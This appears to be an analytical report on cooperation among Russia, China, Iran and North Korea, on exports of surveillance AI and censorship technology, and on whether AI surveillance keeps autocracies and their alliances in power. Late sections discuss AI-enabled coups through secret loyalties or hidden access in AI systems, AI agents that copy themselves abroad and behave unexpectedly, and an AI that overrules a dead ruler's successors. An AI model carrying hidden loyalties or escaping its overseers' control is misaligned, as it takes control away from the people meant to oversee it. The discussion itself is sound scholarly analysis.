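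Most of the evidence comes from American, European or Gulf officials, who have reasons to emphasise foreign involvement, and Russia and China deny giving Iran intelligence. The best-documented case is probably the one in *Russian satellites help Iran's allies strike Saudi, say data and officials*, an Associated Press investigation by El Deeb and Magdy (2026). A private firm in Geneva examined 40 attacks on Saudi Arabia by Iran's allies in Yemen and Iraq, and found that Russian satellites had passed over the target area in the days around each attack.

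Reconnaissance satellites circle the Earth many times a day, so to judge the perfect match between their passes and the attacks, we would also need to know how often they passed over similar sites that nobody attacked. EconoTimes' *Russian Satellite Activity Near Saudi Attacks Does Not Prove Data Sharing* (2026) points out that the firm had not intercepted any transfer of intelligence. The firm did see passes over a Saudi pipeline become more frequent before drones struck it. Several people, including a Saudi official and a senior member of Yemen's Houthi movement, also told the reporters that Russia was supplying intelligence. Together with the earlier reports, this evidence makes Russian help likely but not certain.

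The analyst Andrea Kendall-Taylor thinks it is too narrow to judge the four countries as a traditional military alliance. She expects their partnerships to outlast the war in Ukraine, which drove them together (Raufoglu, *Russia's 'Axis Of Upheaval' Is Built To Last Beyond Ukraine*). Nobody can check that until the war ends. Russia needed Iran less once it could make Shahed drones at home, which gives some reason to doubt her prediction. But Russia reportedly sent Iran more weapons in 2026, when it no longer needed much in return.

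### What Washington can offer

Russia and China each want things from the United States that Iran and North Korea cannot give them. Putin wants a favourable settlement in Ukraine. Gabuev and Umarov thought that Xi Jinping's priority was to get through Trump's presidency without a major trade war, and that he would not damage relations with Washington for Iran's sake.

China seems to have been willing to trade away some of Iran's interests while protecting others. When Xi visited the United States in September 2026, he and Trump agreed that Iran should keep its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, and that no country should charge tolls on international waterways. Both points went against Iran's interests or limited its bargaining power, especially over Hormuz. Reuters also reported that month that China was pressing Iran to restrain the Houthis. Yet in the same month China vetoed the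 renewal of UN monitoring of nuclear sanctions on Iran.

After the September summit, the United States announced a dialogue with China on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and a channel for discussing AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The dialogue does not include Russia, Iran or North Korea. China is well ahead of these three partners in AI, so it could settle rules for the technology with the United States without consulting them. But an announced dialogue is still far from an agreement, and China has reasons to keep its partners supplied.

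On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way meeting, in Shenzhen. China and Russia, Iran's two most important partners, issued a joint declaration with Trump while the US was at war with Iran. The declaration covered UN reform, oil supplies, nuclear risks and immunity for state officials from the International Criminal Court, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). It mentioned neither Iran nor Ukraine. ABC News' *Trump China trip* (2026) reports that Trump used the occasion to defend the war.

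If Beijing settled its differences with Washington, Iran could lose its main oil customer and a source of missile parts, and Russia could lose access to drone components and Chinese payment systems. North Korea, which does nearly all its trade with China, would be even more exposed. A complete settlement looks unlikely, partly because of Taiwan. The Economist argues, according to a summary in The New Voice of Ukraine, that China benefits when American aircraft carriers are in the Persian Gulf and Western weapons go to Ukraine. But Beijing can hurt its partners without a complete settlement by giving up one of them on one issue at a time, as it did with Iran in September.

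### Help that pays and help that hurts

The alignment has done well at sustaining cooperation. Trade, arms sales and diplomatic support all continued, and some grew, through two wars against one member, the killing of that member's ruler and public complaints about abandonment.

The alignment has been much weaker when helping would have required a large sacrifice. Even Russia's help for Iran in 2026 is weak evidence that it would help a partner against its own interests, because Russia benefited from the war. Al Majalla cites an estimate that higher prices earned Russia an extra €6 billion from fossil fuels in the first two weeks. A longer war also kept American weapons and attention away from Ukraine.

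China has accepted slightly more economic harm. In April the United States imposed sanctions on one of China's largest independent refineries for processing Iranian oil. On 1 May, China's financial regulator told banks to stop making new loans to five refineries under American sanctions. The next day its commerce ministry ordered companies and banks to disregard those sanctions. The government evidently had not decided how much economic harm it would accept to keep buying Iranian oil.

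North Korea is the exception, having sent soldiers to fight Ukrainian forces in Russia's Kursk region. Thousands of them were killed or wounded, by Western estimates. Both governments cited their defence treaty when they acknowledged the deployment in April 2025. Russia pays for the troops, so this isn't selfless either, but it fits Leeds and Savun's finding that alliances between a major and a minor power are less likely to be violated. The exchange may weaken when the war ends and Russia needs fewer shells and soldiers.

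The four states have kept cooperating, but except between Russia and North Korea, they have not made serious sacrifices to help one another. The alignment may last longer because it promises so little, since it can survive disappointments that would end a defence pact. Russia had made no defence pledge to Iran, so it broke none in 2025 or 2026, and Iran had little to gain by leaving partners who still bought its oil and sold it weapons. The alignment is also still young. Counting from the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the four have cooperated closely for less than five years, while even the alliances that ended in violation in Leeds and Savun's data lasted 8.8 years on average.

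## What repression technology do authoritarian states share, and does it tie buyers to suppliers?

Iran, Russia and China supply one another with weapons and parts to use against foreign enemies. Autocracies also trade in technology to use against their own people, such as face recognition, internet filters and phone-tapping equipment. China is the largest exporter of surveillance AI, which automatically identifies, tracks or flags people from cameras, messages or records. Autocracies are more likely to buy it from China in years of unrest. Some of this equipment is hard to replace once a government relies on it. But many buyers have several suppliers, and relying on a supplier's equipment does not oblige a government to side with that supplier in a vote or a war.

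### Who buys surveillance AI from China

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, built a dataset of international sales of surveillance AI, mainly face recognition, between 2008 and 2021. They began with 1,300 sources from a 2019 report by the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and confirmed that 313 described real deals. They then searched the website of every company in the report and news stories about those companies. They extended the search to 2,878 surveillance AI firms in a financial database to avoid relying on Carnegie's choice of companies. Software flagged possible deals and people checked them. The final dataset has 1,636 deals, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importers. China accounts for 250 deals and the United States for 215.

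Those two totals are close, and large economies sell a lot of most things, so the totals alone don't show that China is unusual. Beraja and colleagues therefore compared trade in surveillance AI with trade in 16 categories of other advanced goods, from fields such as robotics, drones and genomics. Comparing the two kinds of trade between the same countries rules out explanations such as a country buying Chinese surveillance AI because it is close to China or gets most of its advanced equipment there. They compared whether two countries traded at all, not how much, because deal counts and customs records have no common unit.

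After allowing for distance and the size of each economy, China was no more likely than other countries to export the other advanced goods, but its advantage over other exporters was 47 percentage points larger in surveillance AI. Chinese police contracts may be part of the reason. The police pay companies to develop the technology and give them government video to train it on, and the same team had found earlier that companies with such contracts became more likely to export.

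Surveillance AI also has different buyers from other advanced goods. Beraja and colleagues put autocracies and weak democracies in one group, so none of their results is about autocracies alone. This group leaned towards surveillance AI over other advanced goods by about 3 percentage points compared with mature democracies. China's exports leaned towards these buyers by 22 points, while American exports had no detectable lean. Self-restraint by American companies does not seem to explain the difference. Only three of the 23 in the data (IBM, Microsoft and Google) had published policies against such sales, the first of them in 2018, and a weaker version of China's pattern appears in deals made before then.

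The timing of purchases better indicates what buyers wanted. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy was one standard deviation higher, its chance of importing Chinese surveillance AI that year was about 7 percentage points higher, or nearly 10 after adjusting for the country's trend, trade and income. The smaller estimate is only weakly statistically significant, and the larger one just reaches the conventional threshold. Mature democracies showed no such pattern. Imports did not rise two years before the unrest or in the two years after it. Unrest was also not associated with more imports of American surveillance AI or other advanced Chinese goods.

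Chinese arms sales also rose in years of unrest, but Chinese construction investment did not, so governments seem to have been seeking means of repression, not just receiving more attention from China. The Gulf monarchies' rescue of Bahrain's ruler in 2011 also came during unrest, but governments that buy from China pay for the help.

These data include only deals that companies or journalists made public, so they miss purchases that secret police keep hidden. American companies may also be less willing than Chinese ones to announce sales to dictators, although the comparisons between China and other exporters still hold when the American deals are excluded. The data largely omit internet filters and phone interception, and they end before companies began adding language models to surveillance products.

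Countries that imported more Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest also saw their elections become less free and fair. Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government's decision to tighten its control may have led to both, and they do not conclude that the technology caused the decline. They found a decline of similar size, though less certain, when the technology came from the United States. They also report that 1 of 21 heavy importers became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 light importers. If imports made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 11 per cent of the time.

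### Courses for foreign police

China also trains other governments' police. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) has recorded nearly 900 Chinese courses for police, security and paramilitary forces from at least 138 countries between 2000 and 2025, and Xi Jinping has publicly promised places for thousands of foreign officers. The training is one of the most concrete results of his Global Security Initiative, which promotes an idea of security centred on domestic stability and protecting the regime. *A New World Cop on the Beat* (Greitens, Kardon and Waltz, 2025) argues that this outreach by China's internal security agencies is a crucial but overlooked part of its foreign policy.

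Much of the cooperation concerns ordinary policing. The Strauss Center's *China's Police and Security Cooperation Agreements* counts at least 205 agreements with more than 74 countries since 2006, mainly about transnational crime, narcotics and counterterrorism. "Counterterrorism" can include pursuing peaceful exiles, as the Uyghur representative's case showed. But democracies also want help against drug smugglers, and many of the 138 countries must be democracies because there are only 92 autocracies.

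For most countries this is also a fairly weak tie. If each course served one country, the average country received six or seven in 25 years. China aimed to train 3,000 officers in 2025, a fraction of the number some other major powers train in a year, according to the United States Institute of Peace interview *How China Uses Police Assistance to Reshape Global Security*. Its gifts of equipment are often as small as a police post or a few motorcycles, though the larger packages contain a lot of surveillance technology. Personal contacts from a course may make small favours easier to arrange, but they seem less likely to make a government accept a serious loss for China's sake.

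### A Chinese firewall for export

An internet filter involves a much closer relationship between supplier and buyer. Fang Binxing, often called the father of the Great Firewall, China's internet censorship system, founded Geedge Networks in 2018. In September 2025 a hacktivist group published 572 gibibytes of files from Geedge and MESA, a related laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences (Sheffey, Zohaib and colleagues, *Geedge Cases*, 2026). InterSecLab, a digital forensics laboratory that analysed the leak, found contracts with the governments of Kazakhstan, Ethiopia, Pakistan, Myanmar and a fifth country it could not identify.

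*Internet Censorship Tools Exported Along Belt and Road* (Tong and Cai, 2025) explains how the product works. Telecom operators install a device called the Tiangou Secure Gateway at points that carry almost all of a country's internet traffic. The device examines packets of data to identify which website or app each person is using, a technique called deep packet inspection, and can then block or slow the connection. Other Geedge software lets security agencies search for people who use virtual private networks (VPNs), which can get around censorship, and turn the results into new blocking rules. In Myanmar, operators reportedly use the equipment to monitor as many as 81 million connections at once, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Exporting the Great Firewall*.

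Geedge and its customers share control of the system. Local officials use a separate program to choose which VPNs to block or allow, while Geedge keeps the inspection software proprietary and updates it remotely from China. Geedge's installations all feed a common database of the addresses that people use to evade censorship. If one customer's network exposes an address, the others can block it almost immediately.

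Sheffey and colleagues extracted 6.9 million working web domains from the leak and tested whether censors in several countries blocked them. Using the same method in both countries, they found 113,796 blocked domains in Pakistan and 3,131 in Myanmar. This gap fits the evidence that each customer sets its own rules, but differences between the networks could also produce it. The tests don't show which company's equipment did the blocking.

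The leaked files contain little about prices or contract terms, and Tong and Cai found no explicit instructions from the Chinese state. Geedge works so closely with a state laboratory that Beijing could presumably make it cut off a customer, but nothing in the leak shows Beijing doing so.

### Russian interception in Central Asia

Russia's best-known export of repression technology is SORM, a technical framework for intercepting communications. The Soviet KGB developed it in the late 1980s, and governments throughout Central Asia later copied it, according to Access Now's *Commonwealth of Surveillance States*. Recorded Future (2025), a cybersecurity company, judges that Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Uzbekistan, Belarus, Cuba and Nicaragua almost certainly base their digital surveillance on SORM. Russian companies such as Citadel, Norsi-Trans and Protei sell the equipment and look for customers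 at trade shows in Africa, Latin America and the Middle East.

Central Asian governments have also used surveillance suppliers from outside Russia. An investigation by the campaign group Privacy International, reported by the Tajik news agency Asia-Plus (2014), found that Western companies were helping them build surveillance networks. The Globe and Mail's *Leaked files show a Chinese company is exporting the Great Firewall's censorship* (2025) reports that Kazakhstan later became one of Geedge's first customers. The country therefore has a Russian-style interception system and a Chinese internet filter.

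### Language models in the package

Language models could make these systems much more useful, because collecting messages is easier than reading them. Minutes and progress reports from Geedge's research teams describe efforts to use language models to analyze huge volumes of intercepted data, including people's location histories, according to Vanderbilt University's *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026). With such a tool, an officer might ask for a summary of one person's contacts and movements instead of searching several databases.

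The Chinese Communist Party already uses language models to automate censorship and improve surveillance, according to *The party's AI* (2025) by ASPI, an Australian think tank. Local authorities are also adding vision and language models from Hikvision and Huawei to millions of old cameras, so that police can search video by typing a description (The Decoder, *China turns its aging camera network into an AI-powered mass surveillance apparatus*).

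The evidence about exports is weaker. In an English-language press release from September, Hikvision (2026) advertises video products that "understand" what they see and respond to ordinary language. Advertising in English shows that the company wants foreign customers, and the Geedge documents show what Geedge's researchers were trying to build, but neither proves that a foreign police force is using a language model to find dissidents. However, Geedge can add features to its customers' systems through software updates, so a government that already has its filter might get a language model without signing a new contract or buying much new hardware.

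### What would make leaving costly

A buyer depends on its supplier if it would lose a lot by switching. An internet filter soon becomes less effective without updates, because VPN providers keep changing their addresses and the ways they disguise their traffic. If Pakistan fell out with China, it could keep the equipment in its telephone exchanges but might lose the updates and the common database. Its technicians would have to learn another system and perhaps convert years of records to a new format.

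Geedge's database also gives its customers a reason to value one another, whereas most technology sales connect each buyer only to the supplier. Every new customer makes the filter slightly better for the rest, and a customer that leaves loses access to what the others have found. Unlike the members of Operation Condor, who also pooled their files, Geedge's customers may be helping one another without any contact.

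How much loyalty a supplier could gain this way depends partly on the price of its systems. Beraja and colleagues put the median Chinese contract at $22.5 million, although they had prices for only about 5 per cent of all deals. In 2013 the Gulf states promised Egypt more than 500 times that amount in aid. Suppose replacing a system costs $25 million, and the ruler would pay another $100 million to avoid a year of weaker surveillance. The supplier could then demand favours that cost him up to $125 million before he would prefer to switch. That might be enough to secure an extradition or some votes at the United Nations, but hardly enough to make him join a war.

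The ruler also has to believe the threat. If China switched off a friendly government's filter during mass protests, the government might fall and a less friendly one might replace it. Other customers would see this, and some would start looking for another supplier. China could more easily delay an upgrade or raise the price, but those threats would win smaller concessions.

### Other suppliers and downloadable models

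The average autocracy or weak democracy does not get most of its surveillance AI from China. Beraja and colleagues give these averages for the world's 100 largest economies:

| Deals per importing country | Mature democracies | Weak democracies and autocracies |
|---|---|---|
| From all exporters | 18.2 | 8.5 |
| From China | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| From the United States | 2.4 | 0.8 |

China supplied about a quarter of the deals in the last column. Mature democracies bought more than twice as much surveillance AI overall, and nearly as much from China, without becoming its allies. Averages can hide countries with a single supplier, and one filter covering a whole country may matter more than several small camera projects. Still, the averages don't suggest that most autocracies lack an alternative to Chinese suppliers.

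Pakistan has changed suppliers once. Sandvine, a Canadian company, left the country in 2023 under American sanctions, and Geedge took over the national filter, reportedly reusing some of Sandvine's hardware, according to Lantern, which makes software for evading censorship. Georgetown Security Studies Review reports that Geedge's equipment runs alongside other interception systems in Pakistan. If one company's equipment can work with another's, buyers can switch suppliers more easily.

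A government may find it harder to leave a Chinese supplier than Pakistan found it to leave Sandvine. Pakistan could switch because a Chinese company, Geedge, was ready to step in. An autocracy under Western sanctions might find no equally good replacement for Geedge, so Western export bans may strengthen China's hold over the governments that Western countries most distrust.

Models that anyone can download loosen the tie between buyers and suppliers. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) notes that widely available language models can already sort texts, map social networks, recognise names and write code, all components of working surveillance systems. A government with a few capable engineers could combine these functions itself. Many of the models it might use are Chinese. *From open source to global solutions* (Wei, 2026), a Chinese state media article, cites a report by the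 Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the platform Hugging Face that put Chinese open models at 17.1 per cent of global downloads over a year, ahead of the American share for the first time.

China has little control over a model once a foreign government has downloaded it. That government would still need cameras, computers and access to the telephone network, and might want newer models than it can download. But advanced AI could do much of the work that makes changing suppliers difficult today, such as converting records, rewriting software and doing the jobs of foreign technicians. It would then weaken the tie between buyer and supplier, unless the supplier kept the best systems on its own computers.

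### When the supplier can look inside

Access that lets a supplier maintain a system may also let it spy on the buyer. Recorded Future thinks Moscow can likely get into SORM-based systems abroad, particularly those from Russian companies with ties to the security services. A network that carries dissidents' calls may also carry those of ministers and generals. A ruler who worries about a coup would not want a foreign government to know which of his officers are talking to one another, especially if that government might prefer one of them as ruler.

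The Geedge documents give buyers a more definite reason for concern. Global Voices' *How a Chinese company exports the Great Firewall to autocratic regimes* (2025) reports that company staff manage customers' systems from China, and that students at the MESA laboratory have received data about those customers' internet users. Vanderbilt University warns that Chinese-built infrastructure could allow hidden access to the data it collects, but says the documents do not show this happening. The leak also breached the trust of customers who had said little about their filters, because it put a foreign company's internal records about them online.

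Buyers do not always abandon a supplier they distrust. Access Now reported concerns in Central Asia about the security of SORM, but Recorded Future still found three of the region's governments relying on it in 2025. Governments may fear a foreign power's access less than they fear their own public, or they may add a second supplier so that neither controls everything. Kazakhstan's mix of Russian and Chinese systems could be such a precaution, although it could equally be the result of separate purchases made without an overall plan.

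### Do customers take the supplier's side?

The best test would follow the same governments before and after a purchase to see whether they moved closer to the supplier. Beraja and colleagues studied who buys surveillance AI and when, so they did not run this test. But they found that countries receiving more Chinese aid were no more likely to buy the technology, which counts against the idea that China simply gives it to governments it already supports.

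Buyers and suppliers sometimes vote together at the UN, but the purchase does not always come first. In October 2022 the Human Rights Council voted by 19 to 17 against debating a UN report on abuses in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. Kazakhstan and Pakistan both voted with China, as did Qatar, Indonesia and Senegal. Kazakhstan was probably already a Geedge customer, but Pakistan's Geedge system dates from 2023, so it cannot explain Pakistan's vote. Pakistan had been close to China for decades and may have trusted a Chinese filter for that reason.

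Membership in China's newest AI organisation is another rough check on whether buying Chinese surveillance technology ties governments to China. China launched the organisation with 29 countries in July 2026 to cooperate on AI, according to Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026). Beraja and colleagues had found Chinese surveillance AI in 83 countries by 2021, so at most about a third of those buyers joined at the start. More may join later, and membership requires much less of a government than helping China in a crisis.

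In March 2022, 141 countries voted for a UN General Assembly resolution demanding that Russia withdraw from Ukraine. None of the six countries that Recorded Future lists as users of SORM, Russia's surveillance system, voted for it. Belarus voted against it, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Cuba and Nicaragua abstained, and Uzbekistan did not vote. This gave Russia some diplomatic support, but these governments also depended on Russia for trade, migrant workers' jobs or military help, any of which could explain why they didn't back the resolution.

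Besides equipment, Kazakhstan had received military help from Russia in January 2022, when Russian-led troops came to support its president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, during violent unrest. Yet that June, sitting beside Putin at a forum in St Petersburg, Tokayev said that Kazakhstan would not recognise the separatist republics that Russia was backing in eastern Ukraine.

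## Would AI surveillance keep member regimes in power, and would that keep them allied?

Tokayev's disagreement with Putin shows that rescuing a ruler does not guarantee his loyalty. The argument that AI surveillance would still make authoritarian coalitions last longer has two steps: it would help each member regime stay in power, and regimes that keep the same support base break fewer alliances. The evidence for the first step is fairly good when the threat is protests but weak when it is a coup. The second step depends on who succeeds the current ruler and whether the regime still needs its allies.

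### Police AI and protest in China

The best evidence on protest comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), a study of facial-recognition purchases by police in China. It matches news reports of 9,267 episodes of local unrest between 2014 and 2020 with police contracts and with the new software that facial-recognition companies registered. The episodes include protests, public demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. The contracts come from a government database of nearly 3 million purchases.

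Police forces in China bought more facial recognition technology in the three months after unrest in their area. To check that the unrest was the cause, Beraja and colleagues looked at unrest predicted by local weather. A thunderstorm can affect whether people gather on a day when others are protesting elsewhere, but it gives the police no obvious reason to buy software. Purchases rose after this kind of unrest too. A year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

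It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced later unrest, because police buy most where they expect trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition causes protests. Beraja and colleagues compared how places with more and less police AI reacted to weather that tends to bring people out. An increase of one standard deviation in police AI cut the effect of such weather on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in both AI and high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half, whereas cameras alone made little difference.

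AI that hospitals, schools and state banks bought did not have this effect, which counts against the idea that well-run places buy more technology and also have fewer protests. But police forces chose how much AI to buy, so other things they did at the same time could explain part of the result. The estimate of a quarter is also only weakly statistically significant in the simplest version of the model, although it is more significant after adjusting for population.

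The contracts also helped the companies. Two years after its first police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about ten more software products, an increase of 49 per cent, including some for commercial customers. It had also become three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore funded innovation, which gave the police better tools. This cycle could break down if companies feared that the state would seize what they had built. Most members of an authoritarian coalition import their surveillance AI, so they would get the tools, but the innovation would happen in the supplier's country.

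### From fewer protests to longer-lived regimes

A regime that faces fewer local protests will not necessarily last longer. The data leave out national events, and most local disputes in China do not threaten Communist Party rule. Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China owes its stability mainly to AI. In November 2022, after years of heavy spending on surveillance, people in several Chinese cities protested against pandemic lockdowns. Police later used phone data and cameras to trace some of the protesters, but the government also dropped most of its restrictions within weeks.

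Advanced AI could do much more than the facial recognition of 2020. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) examined six existing systems in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, including China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which picks out people in Xinjiang for police to investigate, and Russia's Sfera, which searches for faces in the Moscow metro. They note that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of watching large numbers of people. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989 and roughly twice as many informants, in a country of about 16 million. An AI system that could listen to calls, read messages and write reports would do much of their work, and even a poor government might afford it.

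Opponents can use AI too, for example to plan protests or disguise their messages. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (Dragu and Lupu, 2023) presents a mathematical model in which the same technology helps opponents organise and helps the ruler stop them. In the model, the ruler responds with more preventive repression, stopping opponents before they can organise instead of dispersing crowds later, and better technology makes him more likely to succeed. The model doesn't estimate how large this effect would be in a real country, but it shows that better tools for both sides can still favour the ruler.

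Better tools may also change how much opposition a ruler permits. *The Authoritarian Wager* (Slantchev and Matush, 2019) presents a model in which rulers who can repress political action completely do so, while those with moderate capacity may allow open opposition. AI could move some rulers from the second group to the first. But Slantchev and Matush also argue that people who benefit from the existing order have less incentive to defend it when the state represses opposition completely. A regime that had relied on AI for years might find few people willing to fight for it if the AI failed, as some Eastern European rulers did when they lost Soviet protection in 1989.

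### The problem of guarding the guards

A ruler also has to fear the people who protect him. *Moral Hazard in Authoritarian Repression and the Origins of Military Dictatorships* (Svolik 2012) begins with the philosopher David Hume's remark that a despot might drive his subjects like animals, but must have "led his mamelukes, or praetorian bands, like men, by their opinion". The mamelukes, who were the slave soldiers of Egypt's sultans, and the praetorians, who guarded the Roman emperors, both overthrew some of the rulers they served.

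Rulers who use soldiers against the public make this danger worse. Svolik's later article, *Contracting on Violence*, argues that only the army can defeat a large, organised and possibly violent opposition, and can therefore demand power in return. The military installed or removed roughly two-thirds of authoritarian leaders between 1946 and 2002, according to Knowt's study notes on the article. Protest and betrayal can also combine, as in 2011, when Egypt's army chose not to crush the crowds demanding that Mubarak leave, and then took power itself.

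In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) modelled the same problem for the security agencies that watch the public. The ruler needs these agencies to find and stop opponents, but they can exploit their position. They can use their influence to take some of the benefits of power from the ruler ("politics" in the model), or enrich themselves without reducing his share ("corruption").

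Dragu and Przeworski find that a ruler is more likely to stay in power, and that both he and his security chief are better off, when politics is the chief's only opportunity than when he can choose between politics and corruption. This holds even though a chief who profits from politics takes directly from the ruler. Suppose power is worth 100 a year to the ruler. A chief who extracts 20 from him in budgets and appointments leaves him with 80, while one who takes 20 in bribes from businesses leaves him with the full 100. They argue that corruption distorts the chief's incentives. A chief who lives off the ruler's power has a strong reason to protect it, but one who is busy collecting bribes may neglect his work.

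AI could reduce both problems. A system that reads intercepted messages would not have a human agent's motives to enrich relatives or advance a political career. If human agents kept their jobs, AI could check their bank accounts, calls and meetings for signs of bribery or a plot. If the model is right, preventing corruption would help the ruler survive even if his agents kept all their political influence.

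The ruler would still have to trust somebody. People must install and repair the systems and decide whose orders the systems follow. A traditional secret police force has thousands of members, and conspirators have to win over many of them without anyone informing on the plot. If AI did most of the police work, a few administrators might be able to turn the whole force against the ruler.

### Loyal machines and small coups

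*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a small group might use AI to seize power. Past coups needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, or at least not to resist, and those people could refuse. AI that could do their jobs would remove that obstacle. The paper raises concerns about AI forces openly loyal to one leader, secret loyalties built into AI systems, and small groups with sole access to the most powerful AI.

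In an autocracy, these dangers could help or hurt the current ruler. If Mubarak had commanded an army of obedient drones in 2011, his generals could not have saved the protesters by holding back their troops. But a defence minister or an engineer with hidden access to the drones could have removed him without having to win over any troops. Copying increases this risk because a secret instruction in one system would be in every copy, giving whoever put it there control of the whole force.

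A comment on *AI-enabled coups* at LessWrong, an online forum, adds that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust it, because they cannot easily use people to keep it under control. A ruler who had replaced his human guards with AI would face the same problem. He could divide his forces among several AI systems and have each watch the others, as many rulers already do with rival security services. But the divided forces would be harder to coordinate, and dividing them would not help if all the systems shared the same flaw.

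Client states also have to worry that a foreign supplier could design the technology to obey the supplier. A patron that secretly controlled its client's security forces could stop the client from leaving the coalition, much as Soviet troops did in parts of Eastern Europe. A client that suspected this might refuse the technology, or buy it from a country too distant or too weak to exploit that control.

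AI could also free a ruler from his own party's control. If AI forces had answered only to Khrushchev in 1964, his colleagues would probably have failed to remove him, and the Soviet Union would have moved closer to personalist rule. Such a ruler would stay in power longer, which helps his allies, but no one around him could stop him from breaking his promises to them.

How much longer a regime would last depends on how AI affects threats from the public and threats from insiders. Suppose a regime has a 5 per cent chance of falling each year, split equally between the two.

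| Effect of AI | Yearly risk | Expected life of the regime |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 20 years |
| Halves the threat from the public | 3.75% | 27 years |
| Halves both threats | 2.5% | 40 years |
| Halves the threat from the public but raises the threat from insiders by half | 5.0% | 20 years |

The evidence from China bears mainly on the threat from the public. There is no comparable study of whether AI makes coups rarer.

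### Could AI make these regimes less secure?

The legal scholar Scott Veitch (2025) thinks AI will weaken authoritarian states in the long run. In *Algorithmic A-Legality*, he argues that such states rely on fear and loyalty, and that neither works on an AI agent. The police cannot imprison it or frighten it into confessing, and it can only imitate devotion to the party or the nation. It can also copy itself or move to computers abroad. If a government puts such agents in charge of its security and they behave unexpectedly, its usual methods of control will not work on them.

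This objection is serious if advanced AI turns out to be unreliable, but less so otherwise. A ruler who could count on his AI systems to follow orders, as governments count on missiles to go where they are aimed, would not have to punish them. Nobody can yet guarantee that systems that make their own plans will be that reliable. Letting an AI system command armed drones would also be riskier for a government than using one to search camera footage, so rulers could get many of the benefits of surveillance without giving AI control of their armies.

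Veitch also argues that AI could leave a regime with a larger economy and many more angry, unemployed citizens. Many authoritarian governments justify their rule by delivering economic growth, and AI could provide more of it with less human labour. Competing in AI also exposes these states to the booms and crashes of the world economy.

Unemployed people have more reason to protest but may have less power. Solidarity threatened Poland's government in 1980 and 1981 partly because its members could shut down shipyards and factories. A strike would matter much less if machines ran those workplaces. A government could also pay people to stay quiet, as Bahrain's did in 2011 when it created jobs in its Interior Ministry. But a country that lost jobs to imported AI while the profits went abroad might not have the money. AI could therefore strengthen a coalition's patron while destabilising its clients,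 especially before they find a way to support people without work.

### The same backers after the ruler dies

Even if AI keeps regimes in power, their alliances also depend on who controls each regime. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel found that autocracies tend to break alliances when a new leader has different backers. The important thing for an ally is therefore that the same groups stay in power when the ruler changes, which is different from one ruler staying for a long time.

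In one hypothetical regime, a single ruler holds power for 40 years, and a rival faction takes over when he dies. In another, a party changes its leader every five years, with a 5 per cent chance each time that the new leader depends on different groups. After 40 years, the first regime has changed its support base, while the second has had eight handovers but only about a 34 per cent chance of any such change. An ally that wanted a partner for the next decade might prefer the first regime, but one that wanted a partner for the next fifty years should probably prefer the second.

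North Korea's ruling family has kept power through two successions, in 1994 and 2011, and the country's 1961 treaty with China has survived both. Iran's regime has also kept its partners since Khamenei's death, but that is a short period to judge by.

Succession is dangerous for many autocracies. A ruler who names an heir early gives ambitious officials someone to rally around, but naming nobody may lead to a fight over who succeeds him. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, lists failed succession among the main causes of the fall of totalitarian states, along with war and resistance. Its article on stable totalitarianism suggests that advanced AI could reduce this risk by speeding up medical research that lets rulers live longer, or by carrying on a ruler's goals after his death. In the second case, the AI would control the army and the surveillance system, and error correction would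 stop the goals from drifting.

Longer lives would only postpone the succession. An AI system that followed a ruler's instructions after his death would address the succession problem more directly, and could keep his alliances in place. But he would have to give it enough power to overrule his successors, and they would have strong reason to disable it before it could use that power. More modestly, AI surveillance might help a party or a family enforce a succession it had already agreed on, by identifying early who planned to resist. That could preserve the support base without giving an AI system power over the successors.

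AI might also change whose support a ruler needs while he is still in office. A ruler who needs his generals to put down revolts has to listen to them, and they may value an ally that supplies their weapons or trains their officers. If AI forces replace many of their troops, he can ignore them and may depend more on the companies and engineers who run his systems. The alliance's main supporters at home would then have lost their influence, even though the government had not changed. Research on new leaders would not cover such cases, and there is no historical evidence of how often they would occur.

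### Long-lived rulers who changed sides

Enver Hoxha ruled Albania from 1944 until his death in 1985, with the same party in power throughout, but he fell out with three communist patrons. He broke with Yugoslavia in 1948, sided with China against the Soviet Union by 1961, and lost Chinese aid in 1978 after criticising China's new policies. Siad Barre, who ruled Somalia from 1969 to 1991, signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in 1974, renounced it in 1977 when the Soviets backed his enemy Ethiopia, and then turned to the United States for help.

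Hoxha's security at home may have made it easier for him to change patrons. A ruler who fears his generals has to consider whether they will accept a sudden break with the country that arms them, while one who doesn't can act on a personal grievance. AI surveillance that protected a ruler like Hoxha would have kept his regime in power, but it would not have kept him in any of his alliances.

These cases show why an alliance could still end even if its members' support bases never changed. Suppose two allied regimes each have a 5 per cent chance a year of losing power to a different group, and that the new group leaves the alliance 30 per cent of the time. These changes of power then create about a 3 per cent chance each year that the alliance ends. Suppose other causes, such as quarrels, shifts in power and better offers from outside, add another 3 percentage points.

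| Effect of AI | Yearly risk to the alliance | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 12 years |
| Halves changes of support base | 4.5% | 15 years |
| Prevents all changes of support base | 3.0% | 23 years |
| Halves changes of support base but raises other risks by half | 6.0% | 12 years |

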